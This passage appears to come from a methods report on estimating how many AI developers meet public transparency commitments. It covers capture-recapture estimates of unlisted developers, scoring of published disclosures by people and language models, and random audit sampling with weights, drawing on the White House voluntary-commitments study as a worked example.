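The lists contain $310 + 240 - 150 = 400$ distinct developers. List B includes 150 of the 310 developers on list A, or about 48%. If it also includes 48% of the developers that are not on list A, then its 240 names are 48% of the whole population, which must be $310 \times 240 / 150 = 496$. This simple formula tends to give slightly too high an answer when the lists are short. Chapman's version reduces that bias. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ names on the two lists and $m$ on both, it is

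$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_A+1)(n_B+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{311 \times 241}{151} - 1 \approx 495.$$

So about 95 developers are unlisted. The estimate has a standard error of its own, which the usual formula puts at

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_A+1)(n_B+1)(n_A-m)(n_B-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}} \approx 18.$$

A 95% interval therefore runs from about 461 to 530 developers, or from 61 to 130 unlisted ones. The interval is reliable only if the method's assumptions hold. The most troublesome assumption is independence, which means that being on one list makes a developer neither more nor less likely to be on the other.

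Researchers cannot check from the lists alone whether the lists are independent. They know three of the four numbers in the middle of the table, and any value for the fourth, the number of developers on neither list, would be consistent with those three. Assuming independence gives $160 \times 90 / 150 = 96$ developers on neither list, or 95 with Chapman's adjustment. If being on list A doubled a developer's odds of being on list B, the number would be 192.

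Lists of AI developers are likely to be dependent in this way. OpenAI and Google will appear on almost any list, while a small laboratory that publishes only in Korean may well appear on none. The famous firms increase the overlap between lists, so each list looks more complete than it is and the estimated number of developers is too low. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports that positive dependence is often seen in epidemiology and population studies, where it also leads to underestimates.

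To see how large the error could be, suppose that the two lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, but 100 of the invented developers are famous. Each list includes 90 of the famous developers, with 81 on both. That leaves 220 lesser-known developers on list A and 150 on list B, with 69 on both. Chapman's formula gives about 476 lesser-known developers, so the total is about 576 instead of 495. About 176 developers are then on neither list, nearly twice as many as in the original calculation, and all but one of them are lesser-known.

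Estimating the groups separately removes the dependence that comes from fame, but some dependence will remain if, for instance, both lists are also weaker on Chinese developers. The groups can't be divided indefinitely, because the overlap between the lists in each group soon becomes too small to give a useful estimate. It is better to start with largely independent sources. Epoch AI's database and a list taken from Hugging Face would be a poor pair, since Epoch AI searches the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for new entries.

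Dependence can also be negative. In Poland, employers tend to send low-paid vacancies to public employment offices and advertise better-paid ones on commercial sites, which charge a fee. Employers on one of Beręsewicz and colleagues' lists were therefore less likely to be on the other, which would have made the ordinary estimate too high. They developed a formula for negatively dependent lists and concluded that Poland's official survey was missing about 10–15% of the employers with vacancies. Lists of AI developers could also be negatively dependent if one covered downloadable models and the other covered models sold as a service, because many companies release only one kind. The same pair of lists might have both positive dependence from fame and negative dependence from business models, and it would be hard to tell which was larger.

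If researchers fail to recognise the same developer on both lists, their estimate will be too high. Suppose they miss 15 of the 150 matches because one source uses a company's name and the other uses its laboratory's. The overlap falls to 135, and Chapman's formula gives a total of about 550 developers. The combined list then has 415 entries, 15 of them duplicates, so the estimated number of unlisted developers rises from 95 to 135. Wrongly treating two different companies as one makes the estimate too low.

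*Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) notes that the matching usually has to be perfect for the estimate to be unbiased, and proposes a method that doesn't link records. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) instead corrects for matching errors and provides a simple measure of the correction's uncertainty, which can also help researchers decide how many records to match again as a check. These methods matter for a census with millions of records, but with a few hundred developers, researchers would do better to have two people check every possible match.

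Names that should not be on a list cause a similar problem. If 30 of the developers on list A were out of scope and none of them were on list B, the correct length of list A would be 280 and the correct estimate about 447. Leaving them in would add 48 developers to the estimate, more than the 30 mistaken names. The lists also need to describe the same date. A start-up founded after researchers compiled list A could appear only on list B and look like a developer that list A had missed.

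*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* states that only one of the two lists has to give every member of the population an equal chance of inclusion. Researchers could therefore use a database of notable models that favours big companies, and concentrate on making the other list as even as possible by searching equally hard for small firms and in every relevant language. Companies that keep their models secret would still have no chance of appearing on either list, so the 95 unlisted developers do not include them.

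Capture-recapture would also be of little use for a very small population. If SB 53 binds only a handful of large developers, investigating each plausible company makes more sense than estimating how many are missing.

### How unlisted developers bias the compliance share

The effect of the missing developers on the compliance share is simple to write down. Let $u$ be the unlisted fraction of the population, $\theta_L$ the compliance share among listed developers and $\theta_U$ the share among unlisted ones. The share for everyone is

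$$\theta = (1-u)\,\theta_L + u\,\theta_U,$$

and subtracting this from $\theta_L$ gives the coverage bias:

$$\theta_L - \theta = u\,(\theta_L - \theta_U).$$

The bias from an incomplete list equals the fraction of developers that are unlisted multiplied by the difference in compliance rates between listed and unlisted developers. It is small if few developers are missing or if the missing ones comply at about the same rate as the listed ones.

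Suppose web labels and an audited sample together give an estimated compliance share of 46.9% for the 400 developers on the invented list, replacing the 60% used earlier to illustrate sampling error. The unlisted fraction is $95/495$, or 19.2%. If 10% of the unlisted developers comply, the bias is $0.192 \times (46.9 - 10)$, or about 7.1 percentage points, and the compliance share for all 495 developers is about 39.8%.

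The 10% is an assumption. It seems plausible that obscure developers comply less, since they have fewer lawyers and attract less attention from journalists and regulators. A list can also exaggerate this difference if researchers found some of its names by searching for safety documents, as the pilot employers in the New York study illustrate. But missing developers can also comply more than listed ones. In the search for the EU AI Act's training-data summaries, all the summaries came from developers missing from the initial set.

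Researchers who do not want to assume anything about whether the unlisted developers comply can report bounds. If none of the 95 comply, the share is $0.469 \times 400/495$, or about 38%. If all of them comply, it is about 57%. The gap between the bounds always equals the unlisted fraction, here 19 percentage points, so the only way to narrow it without assuming anything about the missing developers' compliance is to find more of them.

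These bounds assume the estimate of 95 is correct. The calculation that separated famous firms from the rest gave 176 unlisted developers, which would widen the bounds to about 33% and 63%. A careful study would report both pairs of bounds, because the lists give no reason to prefer the narrower pair.

Auditing more developers would not resolve this uncertainty, because an audit can only select developers that are on the list. Suppose the true share for the whole population is 39.8%, and researchers audit 100 of the 400 listed developers and find that 47 comply. Their 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 56%, which just includes the true share. If they audited 300 and found that 141 complied, again 47%, the interval would narrow to about 44% to 50% and exclude the true share, because a larger audit makes the estimate for the list more precise without correcting for the missing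 developers.

Some of the money for a larger audit would be better spent on searching for unlisted developers. Researchers could search one country or language much more thoroughly than the rest and check whether the developers they find have published what they should. Twenty such developers would not be a random sample of those still missing, since they would probably be easier to find, but they would provide some evidence about the compliance rate among missing developers, which researchers would otherwise have to make up. If two of the twenty complied, an assumption of 10% would look reasonable, but if twelve did, the list's 46.9% might be too low.

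## Collecting and scoring public disclosures

Once researchers have a list of developers, they give each one a web label by finding its public documents and judging whether those documents pass the disclosure test. Suppose 220 of the 400 developers on the invented list, or 55%, get a yes. Some of the 400 labels will be wrong. The search may miss a document, so that a developer that complies gets a no. The scorer, whether a person or a language model, may also misjudge a document that the search finds, which can produce a wrong yes or a wrong no.

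Missed documents and lenient scoring can produce the same total. Suppose there are 400 developers. If 240 comply and the search missed 20 of their documents, the web labels will show 220 compliant developers. They will also show 220 if only 190 comply and the scorer wrongly passed 30 vague documents. The true compliance share is 60% in the first case and 47.5% in the second. A more thorough search would recover the 20 missing documents, but only clearer criteria or more careful scoring would remove the 30 wrong passes. Researchers should therefore record the reason for every no, so that "no document found" stays separate from "document found but insufficient".

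### Finding the right document

Scorers who check only a developer's website or the model card for its latest release will fail many developers that have disclosed what they should. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) looked for evidence on 20 ethical topics, such as energy use and workers' pay, in the documentation of 26 models that can write computer code. When they read only the model cards, they found nothing for 55% of the combinations of model and topic. When they also read the technical papers, dataset pages, code repositories and company profiles that the cards linked to, the figure fell to 34%, which means the linked sources filled nearly two in five of the apparent gaps.

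Most of the extra evidence came through links that a program can read, so following them takes little effort. However, Xu and colleagues followed links only one step from each card, and some information was further away. For three models in the OLMo family, for example, the description of the original training data was attached to the earlier models they were built from.

Searching for a standard title or heading doesn't work well because developers use different names for the same kind of information. In the model cards that *AI Transparency Atlas* examined, developers used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. OpenAI's safety framework is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a search for "safety framework" could miss both.

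*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that companies often removed documents from their websites or buried important ones several layers deep. A good search therefore includes legal pages, research pages and old announcements as well as the main menu. Researchers should also put the same effort into every developer, as the New York hiring study did by setting a time limit. Otherwise they will tend to keep looking when they expect a famous company to have published something, and give up sooner on a company they have never heard of.

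Smaller companies' disclosures can be harder to collect. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) collected the annual reports of companies listed on British stock exchanges. Their main supplier covered about 95% of companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large firms, but only around 28% of those on AIM, a market for smaller ones. They filled many gaps from the official company register, but still had no usable report for 107 of 1,469 companies, even though annual reports are compulsory. If small AI developers' documents are similarly hard to collect, those developers will look less compliant than they are.

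Searching only in English can also miss disclosures. A developer may publish its framework only in Chinese or Korean, or publish an English summary that leaves out required parts. Researchers need to search in the developer's own language and judge the original text, using a translation alongside it if necessary. The White House study cannot be used to estimate how many documents an English search would miss, because all sixteen of its companies publish in English.

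A search can also return a document that looks right but describes a different model. The model cards for Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeQwen1.5 link to code repositories that have been renamed and now describe Qwen3 models. The largest StarCoder2 model links to a paper that reports carbon emissions for the two smaller models, with figures for the largest promised for later. Xu and colleagues found that their language model gave the largest model a full score for emissions based on that paper, although they could not find the figure anywhere. Removing such mistakes barely changed their averages, but in a yes-or-no test each one can change a developer's label from no to yes.

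Whether a document about an older model counts depends on the commitment. The White House study used the Claude 3 model card to credit Anthropic with describing the limitations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An older model's card would not be enough under California's SB 53, which requires a transparency report for each new frontier model. A safety framework usually covers the whole company, so its age matters only if the commitment requires regular reviews.

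Scorers also have to check which companies a document covers. Australia requires large companies to publish statements about modern slavery in their supply chains, and the government keeps a register of these statements. *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of the statements, warns that the register's categories are unreliable. The register labels some statements "joint" although only one company presents them, and labels others "normal" although a parent company issued them for many subsidiaries. A researcher who relied on the labels could record those subsidiaries as having published nothing. For AI developers too, the text of a document is a more reliable guide to which companies it covers than the page where it appears.

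Web pages change, so researchers should save a copy of everything they score, along with its address, the date and a checksum. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file that will almost certainly change if the file changes. Xu and colleagues fetched all 77 of their documents on 27 August 2026 and recorded a checksum for each. The White House study set a cut-off of 31 December 2024, but several of its references have access dates in May 2025. Its researchers released their compiled sources, but a reader who opens one of those pages today cannot tell what it contained at the cut-off.

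### Turning a promise into yes-or-no questions

Few commitments come in a form that anyone can score. Researchers could turn the Seoul promise, for example, into three questions:

- Had the developer published a framework on its own website by the deadline?
- Does the framework describe at least one level of capability or risk that the developer would not accept?
- Does it name a specific action the developer will take if a model reaches that level?

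Borderline answers are the hardest to score. A promise to "take appropriate measures" names no action, so it should probably fail the third question, while a promise to delay release until a named safeguard is in place should pass. Scorers need written examples like these before they begin, because the line between vague and specific can determine the result. Jaworski and Sutton found that 41.2% of British annual reports published in 2025 mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% discussed it in substantive terms. They counted a discussion as substantive if it described a specific mechanism and concrete controls, measurable targets or named systems. *AIMSCheck* (2025), a system for reviewing modern slavery statements, must also distinguish evidence of action from corporate jargon.

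Reasonable people will choose different questions and get different scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each framework on 65 criteria and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Some of these scorecards also count safety research and model cards, so both rankings could be right. Readers need to see the questions to know what a score means.

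Requiring a yes to every question also makes scoring errors more likely to fail a compliant developer than to pass a noncompliant one. Suppose a scorer gets each of the three questions above wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. A developer that meets all three then has a $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%, chance of failing, while one that meets only two has a $0.05 \times 0.95^2$, or 4.5%, chance of passing. Each added question raises the chance that a compliant developer fails, so a long list of criteria can lead to an underestimate of compliance even when scorers rarely err on any one question.

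The scorer should keep the passage that justifies each positive answer. Xu and colleagues had their language model supply a quotation for each one, and a program confirmed that all 2,589 quotations appeared in the source text. This check catches invented quotations, but a real quotation can still fail to support the answer. Other automatic checks for common mistakes changed only six of 1,447 scores. *SARA* (2026), a tool for auditing European sustainability reports, recommends passages for each of about 1,700 requirements and predicts whether the company meets them. Human auditors can overrule it, and it carries their decisions over to the next version of the report. A similar record would save a lot of work for anyone measuring AI developers' compliance every year.

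### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

The White House study is the fullest published example of this kind of scoring by people. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments cover red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and applying AI to problems such as climate change. The researchers drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the commitments and scored all sixteen companies on each, making 480 judgements.

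The researchers began by collecting each company's main documents by hand. They then used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search engine, for anything the company had done since the start of 2023 that might satisfy each indicator. They read the pages Perplexity linked to and used the results to supplement the manual search. They counted only what companies had deliberately released by the end of 2024, so leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship model.

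Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 items, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 items (75.6%). The whole team discussed the other 117 and agreed on a final score for each. The two scorers disagreed mainly because some commitments were ambiguously worded and companies differed in how much detail they published.

Two people who answered at random would also agree quite often, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa as well. With observed agreement $p_o$ and the agreement expected by chance $p_e$,

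$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The study does not report kappa or how often each scorer said yes, but 53% of the final scores were yes. If both scorers also said yes about 53% of the time, chance agreement would be $0.53^2 + 0.47^2$, or about 0.50. With raw agreement of 75.6%, kappa would then be $(0.756 - 0.502)/(1 - 0.502)$, or about 0.51, which is only moderate agreement.

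Kappa can understate agreement when nearly all the answers are the same, because chance agreement is then high and the correction for it is large. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), two coders agreed on 91% of incidents for one question and 80% for another, yet the kappas were almost identical, at 0.47 and 0.46. A study of a rule that almost every developer breaks, or almost every developer keeps, should report both percent agreement and kappa.

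Agreement also depends on when researchers measure it. Among three human coders in *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a similar measure rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after one person ruled on the disagreements. The higher number mostly reflects that person's consistency. The White House figure of 75.6% comes from scores given before discussion, so it is a fairer test of whether different people would apply the criteria the same way.

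How the team settled the 117 disagreements could have changed the final scores substantially. On the same assumption about how often each scorer said yes, both scorers said yes to about 197 items. The average score would have been about 41% if the team had settled every disagreement against the company, and about 66% if it had settled them all in the company's favour.

| Company | Indicators met, of 30 | Overall score | Public-reporting indicators met, of 7 |
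|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | 5 |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | 7 |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | 6 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | 5 |
| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | 6 |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | 5 |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% | 6 |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50.0% | 6 |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% | 4 |
| Palantir | 14 or 11 | 46.7% or 36.7% | 3 |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% | 5 |
| Scale AI | 12 or 11 | 40.0% or 36.7% | 3 |
| Adobe | 11 | 36.7% | 3 |
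| Inflection | 11 | 36.7% | 3 |
| Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% | 4 |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | 1 |

The six highest scorers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Membership helped them earn points on two indicators about sharing information, but that can explain at most seven points of the 34-point gap.

Two companies have two scores because the study's grid of results differs from its text. The researchers published a reason for every score, so the differences can be traced. For Scale AI, the grid shows a point for sharing information with other companies, but the written explanation gives no point. For Palantir, the grid includes three points for protecting model weights, which the researchers awarded by default because, to their knowledge, Palantir does not develop frontier models.

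Those three points also explain why the study contains two averages for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. In the text, Palantir is one of eleven companies that scored zero, and no company received full marks. Scores fitting that description average 17%. The 22.9% average depends on counting Palantir's default points, so 17% is the one to use.

Default points had a larger effect on scores for the commitment to mark AI-generated content. This commitment had the highest average, 92%, largely because companies that make no audio or image models automatically received all four points. For two of these companies, Nvidia and Salesforce, leaving out the four indicators that did not apply would lower each total score from 15 out of 30 (50%) to 11 out of 26 (42%).

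A zero in this study means that the search found no sufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Adobe received 19 zeros. For ten of them, the researchers recorded finding no relevant evidence, so a better search might conceivably change the score. For the other nine, they found evidence but judged it inadequate. For instance, Adobe red-teams its image generator, Firefly, but the researchers could not tell which risks the tests covered.

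Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required disclosure, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its model weights. A zero for model-weight security is therefore weak evidence that a company broke its commitment, while a zero for public reporting is much stronger evidence because the company had promised to publish that information.

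### Why an average score is not a compliance share

The sixteen companies scored 53% on average, but the share that met their commitments depends on how many of the 30 indicators a company must meet. No company met all 30, so the share is zero if all are required. If half are enough, nine of the sixteen pass, or 56%. That is close to the average only by coincidence. Under the same test, an average of 50% could mean that every company passed by meeting exactly half the indicators, or that only half the companies passed, by meeting all of them while the rest met none.

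The seven public-reporting indicators show the difference more clearly, because they measure a real disclosure commitment. The average score on them was 64%, but only Anthropic met all seven, which gives a compliance share of 6%. If four of the seven were enough, the share would be 69%. OpenAI, which has the highest overall score, met only five, because the researchers judged that its documents did not fully describe the model's limitations and did not set out appropriate uses.

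Items that are easy to disclose raise the average score, so a company can score respectably while omitting the information that matters most for safety. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them, and fifteen listed prohibited uses. Twelve described limitations and twelve described appropriate uses. Only seven discussed risks to society, five published adequate safety evaluations, and five reported the results of adversarial testing.

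The count of five companies with published safety evaluations depends on how the researchers wrote the criterion. They required tests for severe dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, or risks to children. Nvidia had published safety evaluations but received no credit because those evaluations didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Counting Nvidia would raise the compliance share from 31% to 37.5%. A looser criterion is also defensible, because the White House text lists dangerous capabilities only as an example of what the reports should include.

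An average score can show that a company is improving before it meets every requirement, and it loses less information than a pass-or-fail result when a scorer gets one item wrong. But anyone who wants a compliance share has to decide what counts as a pass and count the developers that reach it. Studies that publish the score for every item, as this one did, let other people do that themselves.

### Scoring with language models

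For the White House study, two people read hundreds of documents and made 480 judgements. Asking three questions about each of the 400 developers on the invented list would require 1,200 judgements, and a yearly survey would have to repeat them. *AI Transparency Atlas* used language models to score the documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3, or under six cents each. At that rate, scoring one model from each developer on the list would cost about $24.

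The system divides documentation into eight sections. Safety evaluation carries 25% of the marks, critical risks such as biological weapons 20%, training data and basic details of the model 15% each, intended uses 10%, and the other three sections 15% in total. The sections are divided into smaller items, 23 according to the text but 36 in the published table. For each item, a program searches the web through Perplexity. Three language models then read the results and label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The majority label determines the marks, and the weighted marks add up to a score out of 100.

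The highest-scoring providers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, reached about 80%, and most others scored below 60%. Deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (confident false statements) and child safety are each worth four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148), and also lost 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. A model with no information on any of these topics could still score 88%, so the scores cannot serve as compliance labels unless someone decides which items are compulsory.

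xAI's high score is surprising, since it tied for last place in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Some of the difference may be legitimate. The model card for xAI's Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which *AI Transparency Atlas* weights heavily, while the index asks about many other things. But some of it could also be scoring error, and the paper gives no way to tell. Its authors ran the system on several kinds of model and describe this as validation, but they report no comparison with labels assigned by people.

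Using three models instead of one protects against errors less than it seems to. If each model were wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be wrong less than 3% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would still be wrong 10% of the time, and their perfect agreement would make the answers look reliable. In this system, all three models also read the same search results, so voting can't correct for a document the search missed.

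There is good evidence that models share mistakes, or at least habits that people don't have. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) used three Anthropic models to classify instructions that programmers write for AI assistants. Kappa was 0.67 to 0.80 between the models, but only 0.46 to 0.52 between the models and human coders. Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared five models with three human coders on 2,210 messages, and the models that agreed most closely with one another came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those three agreed with one another about as well as the humans did, and noticeably better than they agreed with the humans. The humans were not necessarily right, but agreement among models is not enough to show that their labels are correct.

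The same problem affects some benchmark results. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) reports that the best inexpensive models matched the reference labels 97–99% of the time. But he assigned a reference label only when three leading models agreed, and then checked the labels himself. This excludes the items on which those models disagreed, which are probably the hardest, and favors models that tend to give the same labels as those three.

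Comparisons with people who worked independently are more useful. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the closest to AI developers' disclosures, two people and a language model scored the same 80 combinations of document and topic from 0 to 5. The two people gave identical scores 79% of the time, and the model matched a person 69% of the time. With so few items, the gap could be partly chance, and exact agreement is harder on a six-point scale than on a yes-or-no question. When the researchers ran the validation items through the model again, every answer it returned gave the original score, though a model can also repeat its mistakes consistently.

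Jaworski and Sutton's results suggest that a language model may mark too many passages as disclosures. They compared a model's labels with human labels for 474 passages from company reports. The model found 97% of the 147 passages in which a company described using AI, but only 57% of the passages it marked that way were correct. This implies that it marked about 250 passages, so an uncorrected count would have put the share at 53% when the true figure was 31%. The model also marked 40 passages as describing harm that AI had caused, and all 40 labels were wrong.

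Even those figures may overstate the model's performance. One person wrote the human labels, and the researchers then reviewed every case where that person and the model disagreed. This review changed some of the human labels but did not cover passages where both had made the same mistake. A fairer test would have two people finish their labels before anyone sees the model's.

Well-written criteria seem to make model scoring much more accurate. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best models matched expert labels 87–93% of the time, using a detailed codebook that two experts had also followed. However, they were coding interview transcripts, and interviewees have less reason than company lawyers to make statements sound like commitments. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) compared AI safety documents and found that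 model scores differed from human scores by an average of one to two points on a five-point scale, although the human scorers largely agreed with one another. The paper suggests this was probably because the models lacked examples or a detailed rubric.

Schmoll and Jatowt (2025), in *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports*, tested models on 190 corporate reports. The models had moderate success at identifying a company's activities, but failed to predict its financial figures when they had no examples to learn from. Newer models may do better, but a person should still check any label that depends on a company's revenue or the amount of computation it used.

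For the hypothetical list of 400 developers, a sensible procedure would start with two people independently scoring a few dozen documents and rewriting the criteria wherever they disagree. They could then test the language model on documents they hadn't used to revise the criteria. After that, they should keep the model and instructions the same for the whole list so that every company is judged by the same test. Correcting the resulting 55% estimate would still require a random audit, because a small trial set may not resemble the whole list.

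Researchers who recheck the 180 developers scored "no" should recheck the 220 scored "yes" just as carefully. A second search for the noes alone would take 45 hours, at 15 minutes each, and would probably find some missed documents. But it could only raise the compliance share, because it would correct wrong noes and leave every wrong yes in place.

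## Choosing and auditing a random sample

The web labels mark 220 of the 400 developers on the invented list as compliant, but the researchers don't know how many of those 220 actually comply, or how many of the other 180 do. They could find out by checking all 400 thoroughly. If they can do only 80 thorough checks, they should choose the 80 developers at random, so that the labelling errors they find are a fair guide to the errors among the other 320.

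The known selection probabilities that make a sample random don't have to be equal, but none of them can be zero. If developer $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of selection, and $y_i$ is 1 when the audit finds that it complies and 0 otherwise, the estimated compliance share is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in s}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $s$ is the set of audited developers. A developer with a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five, because on average the draw leaves out four such developers for each one it picks. The estimate is unbiased whatever the developers are like. Researchers can't use it for a hand-picked sample, since nobody knows what probability a developer had of catching their eye.

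### Famous, cooperative and suspicious developers

Auditors who choose which developers to audit will probably start with companies they have heard of. Suppose they audit the 80 best-known developers on a list of 400 and find that 60 comply, while 130 of the other 320 do. The audit gives a compliance share of 75%, but the true share is 190 out of 400, or 47.5%. Reading the 80 companies' documents more carefully would not narrow this gap.

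If auditors replace developers that are slow to respond with more cooperative ones, their estimate will probably be too high. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey also received the institute's five highest scores.

If a regulator investigates only the most likely offenders, as one with few staff has good reason to do, the share it finds in violation will mostly reflect how well it chose whom to investigate. Complaints are an even less reliable way to choose. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's law on automated hiring tools, relied mainly on them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), state auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Few complaints could therefore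 mean that employers were obeying the law or that complaints weren't reaching the department. The auditors recommended research into why complaints were so rare, but Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department declined.

Sampling documents at random instead of developers can also bias the estimate. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the bias audits under the New York law that they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. A random draw from those 116 audits would be more likely to pick an organisation with many audits than one with a single audit, and would never pick an employer that had published nothing. Researchers estimating a share of developers therefore need to sample developers first and then look for their documents.

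Researchers fix the list on a stated date, number the developers, and have a computer select the whole sample at once. They can publish the seed, the number that starts the computer's random sequence, so that anyone can repeat the draw and check it for tampering. After the draw, they should not replace a developer that is hard to assess with an easier one.

### How many developers to audit

The formula for the standard error at the start of the report contains the factor $1 - n/N$, which statisticians call the finite-population correction. Its effect is negligible in an opinion poll of a large country but substantial with a list of 400 developers. The table gives the margin of error at 95% confidence, assuming that every developer has the same probability of selection and that the true share is near 50%, where the margin is widest.

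| Developers audited, of 400 | Margin without the correction | Margin with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.7 points | 14.9 points |
| 80 | 11.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 196 | 7.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 300 | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 0 |

To find the sample size for a chosen margin $d$, researchers can first calculate the size they would need for an unlimited population and then reduce it:

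$$n_0 = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}, \qquad n = \frac{n_0}{1 + n_0/N}.$$

For a margin of five points and a share near 50%, $n_0$ is about 384 and $n$ is 196. A list ten times as long, with 4,000 developers, would need 351 audits for the same margin, which is less than twice as many.

Sampling saves almost no work when the population is very small. For the twenty Seoul signatories, the formula gives just over 19 audits for a margin of five points, which rounds up to all twenty. Auditing only ten would widen the margin to roughly 23 points. Researchers should check every signatory, and also every one of the handful of large developers that SB 53 covers.

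Increasing the sample from 80 audits to 196 would halve the margin of error on the invented list. Whether the 116 extra audits are worth the money depends on the other sources of error, such as the developers missing from the list, which leave a 19-point gap between the bounds.

### Groups, certain selections and weights

If the researchers draw 80 developers from the whole list with equal probability, they should expect about 44 with positive web labels, but could easily get 36 or 52 by chance. They can remove this source of variation by dividing the list into groups, called strata, before the draw and deciding how many developers to take from each. Web label and company size are sensible ways to divide the list, because both probably help predict whether a developer complies. The strata shouldn't be too small, because the researchers need to audit at least two developers in each, and preferably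 many more, to estimate how much its members vary.

Researchers may want to give the largest developers a selection probability of 1, so that they are certain to be audited. This can slightly reduce precision when the share counts each developer once. If the ten largest developers take up ten of the 80 audits, the other 70 have to represent 390 developers, and the margin of error could rise from 9.9 points to as much as 10.4. But readers will want to know about the best-known companies, and a share weighted by use would be almost worthless without them if, as in the earlier example, ten developers account for 90% of all use.

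Unequal selection probabilities need weights to undo them. Suppose the ten largest developers all comply, along with 28 of the 70 that the researchers drew from the other 390. The unweighted share is 38 out of 80, or 47.5%. But each of the ten represents only itself, while each of the 70 represents $390/70$, or about 5.6, developers. The weighted estimate is

$$\frac{10 + 28 \times 390/70}{400} = \frac{166}{400} = 41.5\%.$$

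Without weights, the estimated share would be six points too high, because big companies make up an eighth of the sample but only a fortieth of the list. Weights cannot correct for developers that had no chance of selection, because no audited developer represents them.

### Where web labels are least reliable

Researchers learn little by auditing a group in which the web labels are almost always right. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, work out how to divide a fixed budget for human answers between survey questions when a language model has already predicted the answers to all of them. For each question $q$ they define a "rectification difficulty", $A_q$, which is the variance left in people's answers after making the best possible use of the model's predictions. If $w_q$ is the importance of the question and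 $c_q$ is the cost of one human answer, the best number of answers to collect is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}.$$

The square root comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule for dividing a sample between groups. Ye and Yoganarasimhan replace the variance of the answers in that rule with the variance that remains after accounting for the model's predictions.

Their rule divides answers between separate questions, whereas researchers measuring compliance have one question and several groups of developers. The same mathematics applies if $w$ is the square of each group's share of the list. When a group contains only developers with the same web label, $A$ is $e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the fraction of those labels that are wrong. If all audits cost the same, the number to carry out in a group of $N_h$ developers is therefore proportional to

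$$N_h\sqrt{e_h(1-e_h)}.$$

The variation in label errors within a group is largest when half the labels are wrong, and is zero when they are all right or all wrong. A group where every label is wrong needs fewer audits because errors that all go the same way are easy to correct, and a few audits would show that the researchers should reverse every label. Ye and Yoganarasimhan make the same point about survey answers, where a model whose answers are always too high by the same amount is inaccurate, but its errors can be corrected perfectly.

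In the hypothetical audit, the researchers divide the list by web label alone. They then draw 48 of the 220 developers with positive labels and 32 of the 180 with negative labels.

| Web label | On the list | Audited | Comply | Wrong web labels in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 48 | 36 | 12 (25%) |
| No | 180 | 32 | 4 | 4 (12.5%) |
| Total | 400 | 80 | 40 | 16 (20%) |

Half of the audited developers comply, but 50% is too high an estimate for the whole list because the sample has a larger proportion of positive labels. Each audited developer labelled "yes" represents about 4.6 developers on the list, and each one labelled "no" represents about 5.6. Weighting the results this way gives the 46.9% used earlier. If the researchers had known the error rates in advance, the formula would have given a best split of 49 "yes" labels and 31 "no" labels, which is very close to the split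 they chose.

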